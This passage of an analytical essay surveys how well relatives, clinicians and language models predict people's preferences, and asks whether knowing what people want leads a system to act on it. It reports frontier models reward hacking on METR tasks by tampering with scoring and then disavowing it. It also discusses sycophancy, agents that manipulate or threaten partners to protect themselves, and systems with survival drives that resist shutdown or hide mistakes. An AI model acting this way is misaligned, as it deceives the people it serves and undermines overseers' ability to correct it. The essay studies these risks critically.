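Asking people what they think helps you predict their answers, but even those who had just heard their partner's opinion on everything got fewer than half the answers exactly right. Across all the groups, people believed they had got about 14 answers right when the average was about six, and their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

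People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues expected this because they had chosen statements that were unrelated to each other. The same lack of carry-over may explain why a general talk about dying helps surrogates so little, if what a patient says about one treatment reveals little about the next.

### Judging a life one hasn't lived

People can make much larger errors than surrogates do when they don't know the patient and have never experienced the patient's way of life. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compares the expectations of 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors with the reports of 128 people living with severe spinal cord injuries. Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive after such an injury, but 92% of the injured people were. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected that their quality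 of life would be average or better, while 86% of the injured people said theirs was. These expectations could affect treatment, since 41% of the staff thought that attempts to resuscitate such patients were too aggressive.

People with disabilities often rate their quality of life higher than outsiders expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Albrecht and Devlieger found in 1999 that 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives several possible explanations. Disabled people may exaggerate how well they are doing, or mean something different by "good". Outsiders may instead be mistaken because they think only about what the disability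 would change and forget that people adapt.

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether patients exaggerate by measuring people's moods during daily life. The study compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times and asked how they had been feeling just before the beep, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

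The dialysis patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38. They were off by 1.7 standard deviations and expected patients to feel bad on balance, when patients felt good.

The patients made a mistake too. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people reported. Even after living with the illness, they evidently didn't know how far they had adapted to it.

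Patients might still use the scale differently, though Riis and colleagues think this unlikely because the gap persists with more precise scales. A more important limitation is that the results measure mood rather than preference. A cheerful dialysis patient may still badly want a transplant, and these results are not a reason for her to forgo one.

In *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Donelan and colleagues (2021) found that 82.4% of 714 American doctors thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others. This could be true on average, since almost half of the people in Albrecht and Devlieger's study did not call their lives good or excellent. But a doctor who assumes it about a particular patient will often be wrong. All these observers had human bodies and could imagine being ill, but they seem to have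 imagined the shock of becoming ill rather than ordinary life a few years later.

### Whose answers language models give

Researchers often test language models with surveys that people have already answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ answers in order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they measured similarity by

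$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the model's answers to reproduce the people's. If people divide evenly among four answers and a model always gives the second, $W$ is 1 and the similarity is 0.67.

The models typically differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only learned to predict text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

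Durmus and colleagues extended this to other countries later in 2023, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from another country brought its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

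Newer studies have found similar patterns. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models with 20 countries. The models generally took a cultural middle ground but most resembled the United States. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places models on a map that social scientists use to compare countries' values. When asked to answer as a "typical person", the models landed among Catholic European countries. When told to answer as someone from a given country, they moved towards that country's position but did not reach it. Their answers also varied much less than those of the country's real inhabitants.

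The effect of language is less settled. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used data from 66 countries and regions and found that models matched opinion well in only a few of them. Unlike the 2023 study, it found that asking the questions in the language of a country's own questionnaire helped, and helped more than other ways of steering the models. The two studies might disagree because they used different models and languages.

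Surveys are an imperfect way to test models. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares people by social background as well as country, questions whether surveys can accurately compare values across cultures at all. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), some questions had the same most common answer in every subgroup, so a model could get those right without knowing anything about the subgroups.

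A model's default opinions aren't the same as its predictions about a user. A Swedish wedding planner can organise an excellent wedding in Lagos if she finds out what the couple want. The defaults do the most harm when the model doesn't know who the user is, or has no other basis for guessing what the user left unsaid.

### Speaking as a member of a group

Developers and market researchers sometimes ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a blind woman, instead of recruiting one. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson examined this practice in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They studied 16 identities with 3,200 participants. For each identity, members of the group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The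 researchers then compared both sets of answers with those of four language models instructed to adopt the identity.

For some groups, the models' responses resembled those of outsiders more than those of members. The training data may explain this, since text rarely states who wrote it and much of what a model reads about blind people comes from sighted authors. The emergency staff's view of spinal injury is also common in books and films, so a model could easily learn it as a fact about injured people.

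The models also gave less varied answers than real members of each group did. Later training can reduce variety by exaggerating small differences in popularity, as it did with the two answers whose 60–40 split among raters became 98% to 2%. Predicting text doesn't in itself require this loss of variety, since a model's training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each thing.

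Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the model a name common in the group instead of a label such as "Black woman", because a name might lead the model to draw on text that members wrote about themselves. They also raised the model's temperature setting, which makes unlikely answers more common. Both changes reduced the problems but didn't remove them. Raising the temperature is also crude, because it adds variety whether or not the group disagrees. For example, doubling it turns odds of 49 to 1 into odds of 7 to 1.

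Flattening can make a model better at predicting individuals, which may be one reason it is easy to overlook. Suppose 70% of a group want one thing and 30% want another. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is right 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the split but can't tell who wants which is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A company that ranks models by accuracy would choose the first model, and the 30% would never get what they want.

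Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, treat systematic misrepresentation of a group as a separate failure from scientific invalidity. Averages can hide both failures. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 and similar models forecast the results of many social science experiments better than one might expect. But an experiment's result is usually an average over many people. Wang and colleagues looked at individual answers, in people's own words, on questions where groups differ, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In September 2026, *Cultural Divergence Preservation* examined ways of diagnosing flattening and caricature.

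### Better evidence from the people concerned

One remedy is to collect preferences from more kinds of people. The PRISM project did this and linked each person's ratings to a survey about who they were, so developers can see whose preferences they are using. But its sample is still skewed, and raters can choose only among the answers a model offers.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. When all the answers people rate express roughly the same values, the ratings can't show that someone would have preferred an answer with different values, and hiring raters from more countries wouldn't fix this. The researchers instead prompted a model to write deliberately different answers to each request, which made it much easier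 for training methods to learn how people's preferences differ. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public collection of almost 200,000 comparisons.

Developers can also model raters individually. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict whether each rater would judge an online comment toxic. The user picks a "jury" of raters, for instance one with more women, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. This method makes it clear whose judgement a system follows, but someone still has to choose the jury.

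Knowing a rater's demographic group adds little to predictions of their judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would judge texts. Adding age, gender and similar facts seemed to help mainly because the combination let a model recognise particular people in the data and learn their habits. The simulations based on two-hour interviews suggest the same, since people's accounts of their lives improved predictions far more than demographics did.

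An instruction about culture is easy to add to a prompt and can help when a model knows nothing else about a person. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that naming a country in the prompt brought recent GPT models' answers closer to that country's survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, it did not help or made the match worse.

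### Predicting a patient's choice

If relatives guess patients' wishes only moderately well, a machine might do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. They took this rule from polls of Americans and applied it to scenarios from the earlier studies.

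The rule, a single sentence about Americans in general, was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates such as husbands and daughters, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. However, these scenarios were easier than average, and many described the patient's chances only vaguely, so the researchers had to interpret them.

The researchers proposed improving the rule with data on age, religion and other characteristics, an approach that became known as a patient preference predictor. However, some patients will always differ from people like them. In one poll, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma, so a rule that refuses treatment for everyone would be wrong about the other 25%.

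The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that such predictions are "naked statistical evidence". If most people in a stadium got in without paying, this doesn't justify fining a particular spectator. Similarly, critics argue, the fact that most people like the patient would refuse a ventilator is the wrong kind of reason to withhold one from her, because it has nothing to do with her own values. The analogy is imperfect because it is always possible to fine nobody, whereas a doctor has to either treat the patient or not, and a wrong guess is bad either way.

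Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded to the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed further training a language model on material from the patient, such as her emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. They argued that its predictions could be more accurate for that individual and would reflect her own reasons. It could also spare relatives some of the distress of deciding alone.

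This only partly answers the objection. Few people write about ventilators before they need one, so a model would have to infer a patient's treatment preferences from what she wrote about other things. If she often wrote about her independence, the model would need data from other people on whether those who value independence tend to refuse dialysis. The prediction would be more personal than a poll, but still partly statistical. People also write to make an impression, and some write almost nothing.

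The disability paradox causes a deeper difficulty. Suppose a healthy woman once messaged a friend that she would rather die than use a wheelchair. A predictor trained on her messages would reasonably predict that she would refuse treatment after a spinal injury, and she might have said the same beforehand. But most people who survive such injuries are glad they did, and she might well have been too. Even with a better prediction of her past wishes, doctors would still have to decide how much weight to give them against what she would probably come to want.

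People who have acted as surrogates also care about who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 of them about predictors in general. Twenty-one supported the idea, but many thought that the surrogate should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that predictors would be biased against minorities or that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had chosen what was best for the patient rather than trying to guess what the patient would have chosen.

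Early tests don't settle how accurately language models predict what patients want. Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions*, invented 50 unconscious patients and wrote several descriptions of each patient's values. Three experts rated the models' recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The recommendations were best when the values were given as a short free-text description. But the invented patients had no wishes beyond those in their descriptions, so nobody could check the recommendations against what a real patient wanted.

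A better test would ask real patients about treatments they might need, and compare how well their spouse, a poll-based rule and a personalised model predicted the answers. It should include many patients with unusual wishes and report kappa as well as raw accuracy. It would still only measure what people say about hypothetical illnesses.

### Membership, data and training

An observer could make these errors because she doesn't belong to the community, because she lacks information, or, in a model's case, because training has biased its answers towards one view. Each cause needs a different remedy.

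If outsiders mainly lacked membership, insiders with the same information should predict better. The results for people give this idea little support. Strangers from one community could hardly predict each other's opinions, and relatives did only as well as a rule based on polls. Membership may still matter indirectly, because the polls and the spinal injury survivors' reports came from the people concerned.

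Outsiders seem to make the most errors where people have written least, and fewer errors once they learn more, as we would expect if the errors come from a lack of information. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* cites a finding that models' error rates were five times as high for societies whose main language has few digital resources. People also predict what their partners want much better after asking them. But more text of the wrong kind wouldn't help, and a model trained on more novels about despairing paraplegics might become worse at predicting what paraplegics want.

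Training can distort a model's answers even when the model has the information to answer accurately. The best evidence would be a model whose predictions are varied and accurate before training on ratings and narrow afterwards. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on ratings reflected different people's opinions from models without that training, but the models also differed in other ways. Asking in a local language has improved predictions, which also suggests that models have more information about some countries than their default answers reflect. In such cases, a developer should change the training or the prompt before paying for more data.

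Few studies separate these causes, because relatives and models rarely work from the same information. A spouse may draw on decades of living with the person, while a model is trained on thousands of strangers' accounts of illness. To isolate the effect of belonging to the same community, researchers could give a neighbour, a foreigner and a model the same interview transcript and ask each to predict the same person's choices. If the neighbour still predicted better, she would know something useful that the transcript left out, and the researchers could try writing it down for the other two.

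## Whether knowing what people want leads a system to act on it

Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use preference predictors to deny patients expensive care. Even a perfectly accurate predictor might not help patients, because its accuracy doesn't determine how the hospital uses its predictions.

The same is true of the assistant that orders the dieting colleague's food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its maker earns a commission of 3 on cake and 1 on soup, and that today she values cake at −2 and soup at 2. The assistant orders whichever has the higher score:

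$$\text{score} = \text{commission} + w \times \text{value to her}$$

Here $w$ is the weight the assistant gives to what she wants. Cake scores $3 - 2w$ and soup scores $1 + 2w$, so the assistant orders soup only if $w$ is above 0.5. Her ratings, messages and past orders can improve its estimate of what she values, but a better estimate doesn't change $w$. Even if $w$ is zero, the assistant can use what it learns about her, for example by offering the cake at four o'clock, when she is most likely to give in.

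### What GPT-4 changed

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In one of his stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should somewhat reassure people who found such stories worrying, because it usually did what its users meant.

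Barnett was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to give a machine a function that rates how good any outcome is. He required the function to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so he thought developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. Understanding values is not enough for this, because a system that understands them might still lie or stay silent. Barnett said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

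Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it pursues. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because all the detail has to get into the system's preferences as well as its predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They would help a little, but they aren't the main problem.

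Rob Bensinger explained why a system might know what people want without acting on it. He wrote that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes elsewhere too, so any pressure to perform well tends to correct its reasoning. But a system that is indifferent to people can be just as good at chemistry as one that cares about them.

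Barnett seems right about the history. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might fit its programmers' intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Language models have made this kind of failure much less likely, since nobody has to write a formula that covers every way a task could cause damage. Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

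Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that a correct answer about what is good does not affect a system's behaviour unless some part of the system gives it weight. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a program could also get an answer by ringing a random telephone number. Another replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This is an advantage, but the model's advice still has no effect unless the rest of the system follows it.

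Bensinger's point about reality is weaker for systems whose developers correct their behaviour as well as their beliefs. Another participant objected that training can penalise a model for hurting people just as it penalises a wrong prediction. Bensinger replied that a system trained to make as much diamond as possible might instead want to calculate digits of pi, and make diamonds only because it has worked out that its developers want them. Training could not distinguish this system from one that wanted diamonds, because both would behave the same way.

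This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, except that the goals being inferred are a machine's rather than a person's. Developers can do more than someone observing a person can, since they can inspect a model's internal states and run it in thousands of situations. But they still need assumptions about how its goals produce its behaviour.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, but he worried about whether powerful systems would care robustly, without other goals interfering, in new situations, and under much stronger pressure to optimise. In the assistant's score, $w$ might be high during a casual conversation about lunch and much lower when the assistant is trying to win something.

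### Acting against known wishes

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models from several developers cheated on its tasks although they seemed to understand what users wanted. METR scored the tasks automatically, and these models exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up, getting impossibly high scores without solving the problem. They showed that they knew users did not intend this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

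What a model says when asked may not be what guided it while it was working. GPT-4o often failed to use what it knew about a character's beliefs, and a model might similarly know that users dislike cheating but not use that knowledge while trying to get a higher score. A reminder should fix that problem, but it would help less if the model gives the score more weight than the user's wishes.

In tests from 2026, precautions taken while a model was working made such exploits less common but didn't end them. Exploits also became substantially more frequent after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which suggests that this training teaches models to give weight to the score. Sycophancy may have a similar cause, since a model can know the right answer and still give the one that pleases the user. Because the test tasks were designed to tempt models, the results don't show how often a model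 would cheat someone who asks it to plan a dinner, but they do show that a model can act against a wish it can describe.

### The case for a vulnerable body

One proposal for making systems give weight to what others want is to give them needs. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft materials that can be damaged, and have them keep their own internal states within safe limits, so that what happens would matter to them. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that an AI system with only the cognitive side of empathy, the ability to read feelings, would be like a sociopath. They wanted systems to be vulnerable themselves. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that safety could emerge if people and models were both sensitive to such internal states. (Damasio, a neuroscientist, is an author of all these papers,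 so their agreement is not independent.)

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, set out how a vulnerable body might lead to caring about others. An embodied system is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs or the machinery that makes its decisions. Some damage is permanent. A system that is to last in such a world needs to keep its options open, and information theory has a measure of this called empowerment. Where actions have predictable results, it is

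$$E(s) = \log_2 N(s)$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of different states the system can reach from state $s$ in a given number of steps. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3. A wrecked robot can only stay as it is, so $N$ is 1 and its empowerment is 0. A system that maximises empowerment will therefore try to avoid destruction without having self-preservation as a separate goal.

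Other agents affect how many states an embodied system can reach. A robot can move a heavy table if someone takes the other end, so it has a reason to keep that person well. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an embodied system doesn't fully control even its own body, so the line between itself and the world isn't fixed. It might come to treat a partner who coordinates reliably with it as part of itself, much as animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them.

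However, this only gives the system a reason to look after those who are useful or reliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention caring for old people as one use. A bedridden man with dementia can't help the robot move a table, and may not coordinate reliably with anyone, so the robot would have the least reason to care about someone who badly needs it. People do look after those who can give nothing back, but they must have some reason other than how useful those people are as partners.

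### Agents that shared food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether simulated agents with needs would help each other. The idea came from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. A high level has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and a low level stays low until the agent eats. Only one agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

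An agent's "drive" measures how far it is from a healthy state, and is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. The agent earns a reward whenever its drive falls. In some versions Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + w \, D_{\text{partner}}$$

with $w$ set to 0.5. They then measured how long both agents survived and how often one passed food to the other.

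Agents that pursued only their own drive rarely shared, and letting them see their partner's energy level made no difference. When the partner's drive was added to their own, they shared often enough for both to survive for a long time. Agents that had both drives and could see the partner's energy level passed food when the partner most needed it.

In a later experiment, agents had to work out each other's needs. The same fixed rule turned each agent's energy level into a visible "expression", a list of five numbers. The agent with access to food learned to infer its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same inference to its partner's expression. This is a simple form of simulation theory, and it depends on the two agents having similar bodies. The agent also had to fetch food from one end of a short track and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. The table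 gives the average number of steps for which both survived, over 20 runs of each kind.

| How the agent used its partner's inferred energy level | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| as information only | 342 | 295 |
| as part of its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The first row shows most clearly that an agent can read another's needs and do nothing about them. The last column is puzzling, because adding a random misreading of the partner's state to the agent's drive also prolonged survival. Yoshida and Man say this needs more research. Results in these versions also varied a lot from run to run.

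The simulations can't show that having needs leads to caring, because the researchers built the caring in. Passing food to a hungry partner lowers the agent's drive by 0.5 × 2.9, or about 1.5, if the partner's drive counts, and by nothing if it doesn't. Not eating carries a 10% chance that the agent's own energy will drop, which raises its drive by about 0.3 on average. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore does better by sharing if $w$ is above 0.1. Yoshida and Man also conclude from their own analysis that sharing can't benefit the agent without the coupling. In an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), they call the coupling term "hypothetical" and conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond regulating one's own body.

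The formula doesn't require the helper to have needs, either. Without $D_{\text{own}}$, an agent would lose nothing by passing food whenever its partner was hungry, and would probably be a better helper. If $w$ were −0.5, an agent with the same body would be rewarded when its partner went hungry.

In another simulation, both agents could move around, and each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This gave each a selfish reason to keep the other alive, yet without the coupling they didn't learn to help. The result seems to count against Christov-Moore and colleagues, but the test probably wasn't fair, because the argument from empowerment concerns agents that plan far ahead and these were too short-sighted. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that far away is worth almost nothing.

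Christov-Moore and colleagues mention a simulation that comes closer to what they need. In it, an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more. But the agent's aim was to keep possible futures varied, and it gave up that freedom when the researchers counted the pet's states as part of those futures. Counting them is a less obvious way of putting the pet into the agent's reward.

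### Needs and rivalry

In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Joe Cruz argued that fully general intelligence will require a body, and that embodied systems will share the foundations of human morality. He took these foundations to be coordination, sociality and an acknowledgement of shared resources. He expected the values of embodied systems to vary no more than people's do.

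People's values vary a great deal, though. Torturers have human bodies, and knowing what pain is like helps them to inflict it. People who have fought over shared land or water also had bodies that needed food and drink. Cruz could reply that most people cooperate most of the time, and that their bodies may be part of the reason. That may be true, but people also have parents, friends, laws and reputations, so their good behaviour doesn't show how bodily needs alone would affect a machine's behaviour. Behaving no worse than people is also a low standard for a system that might run in thousands of copies.

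A system's own needs can also conflict with those of the people it serves. During a power cut, a care robot with a drive to keep its battery charged might depend on a back-up generator that can run either its charger or a patient's breathing machine. If its drive works like the agents' in the food experiment, with $w$ at 0.5, the robot charges itself first whenever it and the patient are equally in need. A robot without this drive would not have that conflict.

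A system with needs of its own may also learn to exploit people's sympathy. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) describe a simulated agent they built that can suffer lasting damage. It learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it, and chooses its words according to how the partner's response would affect the rest of its life. Chen and Chen also describe other researchers' simulation, in which four language-model agents lose power every turn and use conversation to threaten as well as to cooperate. The partner in Chen and Chen's own experiments was artificial, so we don't know how well their agent's approach would work on a person. Even so, people who need honest advice should be wary of an adviser whose survival depends on their reaction.

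Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a system with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, but argue that powerful systems with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. They also think that a system with experience of irreversible damage would be cautious about drastic actions. That caution would be valuable, but it would also give the system a reason to avoid being switched off for good, since that is irreversible too.

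*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers whether systems with alien motives could still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike those in their training. Its author is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to stop systems smarter than people from seeking power over humans. Making the motives more human would not remove that danger, since many humans seek power over others.

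### Who may decide

A system that predicts people accurately and gives great weight to what they want may still have no right to decide for them. Suppose a man has correctly predicted his neighbour's vote at every election for thirty years. His accuracy doesn't entitle him to fill in her ballot. She probably also wants to vote herself, and she would lose the chance to do so even if he marked the name she would have chosen.

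Standing to decide for someone else comes from being authorised and answerable, not from growing up in their community. A doctor who arrived from abroad last week may decide how to treat an unconscious patient because the law and the hospital authorise her. They can also demand her reasons, discipline her for negligence and compensate the patient if she gets it wrong. Surrogates seem to care about who decides as well as about accuracy, since many of them wanted the final say over any predictor.

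Having to answer for decisions also tends to improve them. A daughter who has to explain her choice to the rest of the family may hear from her brother that their mother changed her mind last spring. An AI system can also give reasons and accept corrections, but it is unclear whether blame means anything to it. For many purposes this hardly matters, since customers don't need the software that froze their account to feel ashamed as long as the bank has to explain what happened and fix it. Holding the bank responsible works less well when nobody there can explain the decision or when nobody can undo the harm.

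If a system had needs of its own, it might itself be accountable for what it does, since it would have something to lose. But people who fear punishment often hide their mistakes, and a system that feared damage or shutdown might do the same.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that its Claude models need not feel like outsiders to human civilisation, because humans made them and the record of human thought has deeply shaped them. It also calls Claude a newcomer with unusual power to create and destroy, and asks it to be humble about how much it can see and careful not to override what it has inherited. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. Claude may disagree, and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

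The constitution therefore offers Claude a kind of belonging without the authority that might come with it. This seems sensible while nobody can reliably check what a model is pursuing. But the document describes what Anthropic hopes for, and a company can't decide for everyone else whether its product belongs among them.

The colleague can tell her food-ordering assistant which decisions it may make without asking, check what it has ordered and why, and cancel anything she doesn't want. It might then order her lunch on its own but leave the choice of cake to her, even when it is almost certain what she will pick.
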